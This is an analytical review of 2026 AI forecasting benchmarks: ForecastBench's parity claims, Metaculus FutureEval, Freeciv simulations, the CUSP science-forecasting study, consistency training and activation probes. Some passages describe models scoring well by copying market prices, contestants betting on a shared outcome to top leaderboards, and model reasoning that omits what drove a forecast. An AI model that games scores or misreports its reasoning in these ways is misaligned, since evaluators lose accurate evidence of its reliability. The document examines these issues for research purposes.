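A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the market gives an event a 10% chance and a forecaster gives it 20%. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.64 for the forecaster and 0.81 for the market, so the adjusted score is −0.17. If it does not happen, the errors are 0.04 and 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03.

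Dataset questions have no market price. There the system runs a regression that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together:

squared error = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

Subtracting the question effect allows a comparison between two forecasters who never answered the same question, as long as other forecasters' answers link them.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

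Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. To convert an adjusted market score to the index, the system first adds back the markets' average squared error, which Dominus calls C. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 became 0.0596. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, which gives an index of 100 × (1 − 0.244) = 75.6. The overall score is the average of the market and dataset indices.

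Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the claim was wrong. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 58 points for saying so and 70 points for claiming certainty. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores, because the system averages those scores before taking the square root, so a lower average always gives a higher index.

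The index is also a misleading record of performance over time. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, and by August their score had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traced the drop to C, which had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved.

A new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved, usually after about ten days, and joins the main one after 50 days. Early rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in mid-April. Rankings can also change after 50 days. The institute found, in an analysis Dominus cites, that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions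 after 50 days stayed there.

### The July 2026 parity result

AI systems have been catching up with the superforecasters since the benchmark began. The table shows Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty in the last two rows.

| Published | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI and Grok 4.20, tied) |

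In 2024 the difference was highly significant (p < 0.001). In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and expected the best models to catch up in November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues revised that date to May 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The closest was Cassi AI's system, in which several models research each question and another combines their forecasts. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the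 first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

A high p-value does not establish equality, and this test is smaller than it looks because the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count for as much in their overall score as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. The institute qualifies its conclusion with "likely" and warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

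### Old human forecasts and different questions

All the human scores come from that one round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. The AI systems have answered other questions since then. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so its ranking against them depends entirely on models that link the two sets of questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, calls this comparison a race against people who "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters, who normally work in teams, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through, participants could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. Still, each question had only about eight forecasters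 on average, and Good Judgment says it would normally assign at least 16.

Good Judgment's point about the dataset questions is harder to rebut. The superforecasters first saw the question templates in 2024, but AI teams can now study the templates and practice on years of data from the same sources.

Dominus checked whether the humans had received an easier mix of market questions. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so the adjustment is not perfectly neutral. Correcting for this changes the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favor. The check covers only how uncertain the markets were, and the questions could differ in other ways.

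A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* makes the opposite complaint, that comparing the human score with a single model's is unfair to the model. The human score is a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. The complaint applied to GPT-4.5, but Cassi's system combines several models.

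Testing people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time avoids most of these problems. The Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, does this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot was in first place and five of the top ten entrants were bots. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that the strongest entries are specialized systems. In May 2026, ordinary chat models were still well below professional forecasters. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that chat models were about six months behind the specialized systems.

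### Many entries

The best score among hundreds of entries is partly luck. Dominus tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entries, all with at least 50 resolved market questions, had beaten the market price. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) passed before correction for multiple tests, and no entry passed after a standard correction. Another 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90, including the two that passed, that might be equal to it. If all 90 were equal to the market, about two would pass the uncorrected test by chance.

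Dominus argues that these two results deserve more weight than that, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already scoring well. Much of the data in Dominus's test is the same data that had put the system at the top. A fairer test would score the system only on rounds that began after July.

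### Copying the market price

A system can also do well on market questions without forecasting anything, because the price in its prompt is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. The model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

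Dominus calculated what pure copying would score. If a forecaster submits the market price from the forecast date, both terms in the adjusted score are equal and the result is zero. The index is then

(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3

The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score 0.0076 higher. Copying it therefore gives

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.9

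The table compares this with other scores on market questions in August 2026. The last two rows show medians for the institute's test runs of ordinary models, which answered the same questions with and without the price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the forecast date | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
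| Ordinary models with the price | 68.1 |
| Ordinary models without the price | 51.5 |

Without the price in the prompt, the ordinary models did little better than answering 50% to every question. Adding the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than submitting the price would have.

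Dominus's headline figure is that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than "the price they were shown", even after correction for multiple tests. But the adjusted scores in that test use the price on the forecast date, while the prompt gave an older one. An entry that copied the older price would trail the forecast-date price by 0.0076 on average, so 442 probably overstates how many did worse than copying. For the same reason, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat a harder standard than the one they were given.

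The superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". A forecast close to the price is also weak evidence of copying, because a good independent forecaster would often agree with an accurate market. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for reasonable disagreement.

A model that copies market prices distorts a calibration test much as one that has memorized the answers does. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which the forecasts of crowds and markets generally matched how often events happened. A model that copied these forecasts would have a good reliability diagram, but its user would learn nothing about how reliable its probabilities are on questions that no market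 covers.

Withholding the market price from a model helps only if the model cannot search for it. A tester can instead check whether the model's forecasts add information to the price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster* with 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Their system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the system had some information that was not in the price.

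### Metaculus FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a seasonal tournament formerly called the AI Benchmarking Series, to compare AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots and the professionals answer the same questions, so the comparison doesn't need to adjust for difficulty or rely on old human forecasts. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 scored questions.

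The main result is a head-to-head score between the Pros and a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, it is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

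The figures through spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
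| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to +6 |

The last interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2. The summer result is therefore compatible with a modest lead for either team. The change since spring is also far from significant (p = 0.784).

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, because the intervals do not overlap. Better bots probably explain it, but the questions also changed. If more of the later questions were nearly settled in advance, both teams would have given the outcomes high probabilities, and the gap would have shrunk even if the bots had not improved.

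The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In July 2026, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros had won every season "by a large margin", although that does not fit the last two seasons.

### Calibration on live benchmarks

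The main results of both ForecastBench and FutureEval are accuracy scores. Murphy's split of the Brier score shows what ForecastBench's market score leaves out. The forecaster and the market face the same outcomes, so the uncertainty term cancels:

adjusted score = (forecaster's calibration penalty − market's) − (forecaster's resolution − market's)

A system can therefore beat the market by stating more accurate probabilities or by separating likely events from unlikely ones, and readers cannot tell which from its score alone. The institute publishes the individual forecasts, so anyone can work out which it was.

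Prophet Arena, the live benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, publishes calibration curves. Many of the models it tested in 2025 had small calibration errors. But those models received a fixed set of news sources, so their calibration may differ when they do their own research.

The gain from recalibrating forecasts also indicates how far off their probabilities were. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes one in which Platt scaling improved a system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions. If that removed the whole calibration penalty, the stated probabilities had typically been off by about eight percentage points, the square root of the 0.0065 improvement. But this was a backtest, and according to the review, the system's searches may have returned later information.

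The direction of the error seems to depend on the system. Alur and colleagues found that their models were underconfident, giving 60% to events that deserved about 85%, and corrected this by pushing the forecasts away from 50%. Nel found overconfidence instead, as did Zhang and Stadie. Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement. Nel's models answered once without searching, while Alur and colleagues let several agents search and then combined their forecasts. Combining forecasts tends to produce less extreme probabilities.

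According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most of its winning bots also combine several forecasts, correct the result for past miscalibration, and cap it to keep it away from 0% and 100% before submitting it. A good calibration curve for such a bot describes the whole system. Someone who asks the underlying model for a probability in a chat window gets none of these corrections.

A calibration curve from a live benchmark can also mislead if the tester draws it too early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events that might happen within five years. After one year, perhaps four have happened, and those questions have resolved "yes". The other 96 questions remain open because those events could still happen. A curve drawn from only the resolved questions would show that events given a 20% chance happened 100% of the time. Waiting for every deadline, as described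 earlier, removes this distortion.

Small samples also limit these benchmarks. If 300 questions are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds 30. At a stated probability of 80%, the observed frequency then has a standard error of about seven points, so a moderate miscalibration could easily go undetected in a single season. The superforecasters' 57 market questions would average fewer than six per bin.

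### Simulated worlds

A tester can use a computer game to create outcomes that nobody has seen and learn them within hours. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization, in which several civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars.

The software plays a game with computer-controlled players and takes a snapshot at turn 60. A forecaster receives a written report of about 300 lines, with a few maps and the history of each civilization's treasury, cities and technologies. The questions concern seven later turns, from 90 to 270. One example is whether the Komi, who have 19 cities at turn 60, will have more than 25 at turn 240. The software then reveals the later turns and scores the forecasts.

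The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 that ask for a number, such as the size of a treasury. For each numerical question, the forecaster gives five values, including one that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. Researchers can also change a saved game and replay it to score conditional forecasts.

Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models, whose average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average across models was 0.205 for questions about turn 90, peaked at 0.287 for turn 210 and was 0.264 for turn 270. The models had little trouble reading the reports, since their Brier scores on questions about turn 60 itself were all below 0.032.

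The models scored 0.287 on the turn-210 questions, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Murphy's split gives a minimum for their miscalibration. Because uncertainty is at most 0.25 and resolution cannot be negative, the average calibration penalty must be at least 0.037. This means the stated probabilities had a root-mean-square calibration error of at least 19 percentage points.

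The numerical forecasts show a similar problem with bad outcomes. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, treasuries at the two latest points fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, so the model had greatly underestimated the risk of a collapse. A real-world benchmark might need years to collect enough collapses to reveal this error.

This speed comes with less realism. The game has fixed rules, and its computer-controlled players do not adapt as people would. Forecasters don't need to search for evidence or judge which sources to trust, because the report contains all the information they get. Across 30 models, the ranking on the yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was higher for turn 90 (0.63) and not significant for turns 150 to 210. A model's results in the game are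 therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy on real events, and Lee and colleagues do not test whether calibration in the game carries over to real events.

The effective sample size is also smaller than the number of questions, because all of them come from 11 games and one unexpected war can decide hundreds of answers at once. A small trial with people was inconclusive too. The combined forecasts of ten participants on 24 numerical questions were about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges.

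Running more games would fix the shortage of independent outcomes. Lee and colleagues also propose replaying the same game many times from turn 60 with different random numbers, which is impossible with real events. If the Komi passed 25 cities in 30 of 100 replays, a tester could compare a model's forecast on that single question with 30%.

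## What a clean record shows about other judgments

A live benchmark can rule out memorized answers, but its results may still be based on too few independent events. The benchmark also covers only certain kinds of questions, and a model may be worse calibrated on others.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model gives 90% to a group of claims, but only 80% of such claims come true. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent questions needed is about

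n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² = 85

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single outcome at true frequencies of 90% and 80%. An observed frequency counts as significantly different from 90% if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. The 0.84 adds enough margin for 80% of tests to find a significant difference.

All 85 questions must come from the same confidence group. If a tenth of a model's forecasts fall into that group, the whole test needs about 850 questions, compared with the 300 in KalshiBench.

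The calculation also assumes independent outcomes, but many questions may depend on one event. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group, the tester has to multiply the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For groups of ten questions with a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the test needs about 240 questions instead of 85. With a correlation of 1, each group would count as a single question, and the test would need about 850.

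| Stated probability | True frequency | Independent questions | Groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85 | 240 |
| 60% | 50% | 190 | 530 |
| 90% | 85% | 315 | 880 |

Even these larger numbers are based on the assumption that the groups are independent. Paleka and colleagues point out that an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic probably affects almost every question about its period.

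### Betting on a shared outcome

When many questions depend on one event, a forecaster can top a leaderboard by betting on that event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin flipped in secret. Every later coin in the contest has a two-thirds chance of landing the same way as the hidden coin. One forecaster bets that the hidden coin landed heads and gives heads a 67% chance on every later flip. Another bets on tails and gives heads 33%. An honest forecaster, who does not know how the hidden coin landed, gives 50%.

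Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ranking. Over a large number of flips, the results are:

| Forecast of heads | Brier score, hidden heads | Brier score, hidden tails | Average | ECE, hidden heads | ECE, hidden tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

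The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second in every contest. The winner also looks perfectly calibrated, while the honest forecaster seems to be off by 17 points. The honest forecaster's ECE would fall to zero only over more contests, each with a new hidden coin, because extra flips within a contest all depend on the same coin.

A real example would be a set of questions asked in September 2024 about US policy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depended on the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners, but one who assumed a particular winner would have had a good chance of doing better on the whole set.

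The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models use such strategies, but a model can benefit without one. Among hundreds of entries, some will lean the right way by accident, and those will rank highest. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that any one election affects only one period.

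### CUSP and forecasts of scientific advances

The track-record argument works only if new questions are the same kind as the old ones, but forecasting benchmarks cover a narrow range. Paleka and colleagues cite a count in which 3,353 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions concerned security and defense. Nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts and asked whether a type of event would become more common in some country. A good record on such questions may be weak evidence that forecasts on other topics, such as scientific progress, are reliable.

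In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scientific advances. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 events in eight disciplines, from January 2024 to March 2026. Most are findings published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or in widely read AI papers. The researchers dated each paper by its first public appearance, even if that was a preprint.

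CUSP has 17,429 questions of four types:

- Will a given advance happen by a certain date? (6,411 yes-or-no questions)
- Which of four technical approaches will achieve it? (4,128 multiple-choice questions)
- How could someone achieve it? (4,135 open questions, which another model grades from 0 to 10)
- When will it become public? (2,755 questions that ask for a month and year)

The table shows the results for events after each model's training cutoff. Guessing would score 50% on the first type and 25% on the second.

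| Model | Will it happen? | Which approach? | Own solution | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

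Calibration also depended on the type of question. On multiple-choice questions about approaches, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.033 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.022, while the other four models had at least 0.2. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, all six were overconfident, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. A tester who had seen only the multiple-choice results for GPT-5.4 and Claude would have trusted their yes-or-no forecasts far too much, even though both types of question came from the same papers.

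Difficulty may explain part of the contrast. A model that was 80% confident in every answer would look well calibrated where it was right 79% of the time and badly overconfident where it was right 49% of the time. But the good multiple-choice results probably reflect more than a chance match between confidence and difficulty. On a random subset of 500 events, the reported figures imply that GPT-5.4 was about 81% confident on events after its cutoff and right on 82%, Claude was about 71% confident and right on 72%, and DeepSeek-R1 was about 90% confident but right on only 57%.

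A supplementary table splits calibration in this subset by training cutoff. Each cell below shows ECE before and after the cutoff, without web search. "True claims" are yes-or-no questions about the actual advance, and "altered claims" are about a version the researchers changed so that the answer should be "no".

| Model | Events before and after | True claims | Altered claims | Approach | Date |
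|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 377, 123 | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.321 → 0.339 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 214, 286 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.311 → 0.251 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 119, 381 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.497 → 0.564 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.497 → 0.278 |

ECE rose in eight of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 0.08, and the two largest changes were decreases. The gap between true and altered claims was often larger than any change at the cutoff. This gap arose partly because GPT-5.4 tended to answer "yes", which helped it on the true claims, while Claude tended to answer "no".

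Accuracy also changed little at the cutoff. On the full benchmark, the four models with events on both sides of their cutoffs chose the right approach 3 to 6 percentage points less often after the cutoff, and their yes-or-no accuracy changed by between −1 and +5 points. As shown earlier, a small drop does not rule out memorized answers. The researchers also removed new names and terms from the questions, which may have kept the models from using what they remembered.

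### Limits of the CUSP results

The yes-or-no questions are the weakest part of CUSP. GPT-4o wrote them from the papers' abstracts, and another model, Grok-3, checked them. The questions answered "no" do not describe advances that people tried and failed to achieve. For example, one abstract reported that interactions between metals dominated the effects of the oxide supports in certain catalysts. The question added a size limit, asking whether a method would show this "for particle sizes below 2 nm". Its answer is "no" only because the abstract does not mention that limit.

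Results with web search suggest that such questions are hard to answer even in hindsight. With unrestricted search on the 500-event subset, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 96% of the time but got only 60% of the yes-or-no questions right. On altered claims from after its cutoff, search raised its ECE from 0.211 to 0.527, probably because it found the real paper and overlooked the change. GPT-4o reached 78% on the yes-or-no questions with search, so most of them have an answer that a model can find. Still, the poor calibration on these questions partly reflects models' failure to notice small changes in wording.

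Wu and colleagues add that all six models did worse than always answering "no", which would be right on 57% of the yes-or-no questions. But they describe their score as an average over true and altered claims, and always answering "no" would get 50% on that average.

The way CUSP selects advances is also a simpler explanation for the late date predictions than excessive caution. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances each have a 10% chance of arriving in any given year of the next decade. An honest forecaster would predict a date about five years away for all of them. Only the one that arrives early would enter the benchmark, and its forecast would look years too late.

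Wu and colleagues also gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 AI-related events. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and chose the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 52.5% and 40% for GPT-4o. This suggests the evidence supported better forecasts than GPT-4o made. However, the people took the test after many of the events had happened. They were supposed to skip anything they recognized, but a faint memory could have helped them, as it helps a model. GPT-4o is also much older than the strongest models in the study.

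### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Testers can score it only if the condition comes true. If half of the conditions come true, testers who need 85 scored questions have to start with 170. The scored questions are also mostly ones whose conditions were likely, so they give little evidence about forecasts that depend on unlikely conditions.

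Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark. Until the results are available, the earlier test is a reason not to assume that systems that do well on ordinary questions will also do well on conditional ones, but it shows little about current models.

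People often ask conditional questions to learn what a decision would cause, but they may not learn this even from a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast. In Alexander's example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad whoever governs.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The challenger wins 80% of the time if it is weak and 30% of the time if it is strong. The next year is bad 70% of the time after a weak economy and 20% of the time after a strong one, whoever wins. Then

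P(bad year if the challenger wins) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 56%

P(bad year if the challenger loses) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 31%

A model that gave these two figures would be perfectly calibrated on both questions. But a voter would be wrong to take the 25-point difference as the effect of electing the challenger, because in this example the election has no effect.

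The remedy Alexander describes is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately. In the example, the chance of a bad year is 70% after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins, so the winner's apparent effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the forecaster includes every circumstance that matters. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

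Nobody can score a causal forecast about a real election, because it compares what happens with and without some change, and only one of those can be observed. In a simulated world, researchers can replay a saved game with one change and observe the effect. Such a test could show whether a model does worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones, but we don't know whether the difference would be similar for real events.

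### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander also says that good forecasters do unusually badly when they make predictions about AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and six were still unsolved.

On September 8, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of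 a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set an unreleased model to work on all six open problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. The model had been in training only since late August, so outside forecasters could have known little about it earlier in the summer.

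One such surprise does not show that the forecasters were miscalibrated, since events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. But these misses are not independent because, like the coin flips, they all depend on one hidden factor, the overall speed of AI development. Ten misses in the same direction may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

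Forecasters have sometimes come close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the best scores on several AI benchmarks at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The large errors were again underestimates. Forecasters expected 60% on the computer-use test OSWorld, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low.

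The six models in CUSP made the same kind of error on a question whose answer was not yet known. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use test, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

### Judgments that nobody can score

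Some forecasts take decades to resolve, and others, such as those about what would have happened under a different policy, never do. A record on short-term questions may not carry over to either kind. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Paleka and colleagues raise the same doubt about models and cite research on financial markets.

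One substitute for outcomes is to check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent with one another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%.
- If one event implies another, it cannot be more likely. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

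If a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, at least one figure must be off by ten points or more, because the true probabilities add up to 100%. But forecasts can be consistent and still wrong, as when someone in a desert forecasts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day. A model that has memorized the outcomes can be consistent too, so a consistency check does not detect memorization.

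In one test, a system built on GPT-5.1 with web search gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that had an average squared error of 0.047. If this error measures how far the two probabilities' sum was from 100%, the typical gap was about 22 percentage points (the square root of 0.047).

To reduce such contradictions, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions related to each original one and had the GPT-5.1 system forecast all of them. They then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy on the original questions and consistency across the group, and penalized large departures from the first forecasts.

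The final test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions published from May to July 2026, after the release of both models. The table compares the trained model with other methods. Negative numbers mean lower Brier scores or fewer violations than in the original forecasts. "Sums" covers the first two rules, and "order" covers the third.

| Method | Brier score | Violations: sums | Violations: order |
|---|---|---|---|
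| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Combining ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

Two methods removed every consistency violation, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them worse. A perfect consistency score therefore did not indicate accuracy. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the evidence in the reasoning.

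That evidence may have included leakage, because the GPT-5.1 system searched for news through a date filter. If a search for one related question found a report of the outcome, the trained model could have used it to correct the forecast for the original question. The gain in accuracy might then be smaller for events that are still undecided.

### Signals from internal activations

A model's confidence may also show in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used activations to estimate whether a forecast was correct, without asking the model how confident it was.

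They combined the activations from each token of the model's reasoning into one summary, in the simplest case by averaging them. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns the summary into a probability that the forecast is right. The forecasting model did not change. Most of the work used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, and questions from OpenForesight, the set written from news articles.

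The probes had a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence. The researchers found the same for two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. For each of these, they trained a probe on 11,835 forecasts for 3,945 questions and tested it on 2,960 held-out forecasts.

The probes also picked up influences that were missing from the written reasoning. In 23% of cases where the researchers removed an article that had strongly affected a forecast, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Across all such removals, the size of the change in the forecast correlated at 0.22 with the change in the reasoning and at 0.57 with the change in the probe's output. The probes predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Probes could help people running a backtest, because reasoning that looks clean may omit what drove a forecast.

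A probe learns from examples labeled right or wrong, so it is only as good as those labels. If the model had memorized many of the training answers, the probe could learn to recognize the activations that go with recall. It would then look well calibrated on other memorized questions but have no recall to detect on open ones. The supplied articles can cause a similar problem. Sarfati and colleagues found that forecasts were most accurate when the articles contained the answer, so a probe might partly learn to detect whether the answer was in the prompt.

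Testers need clean outcomes both to train a probe and to check it. For a question that never resolves, they have to assume that a probe trained on resolved questions still works. If they used the model's stated confidence instead, they would have to make the same assumption about it, although the probe may be better calibrated to start with.

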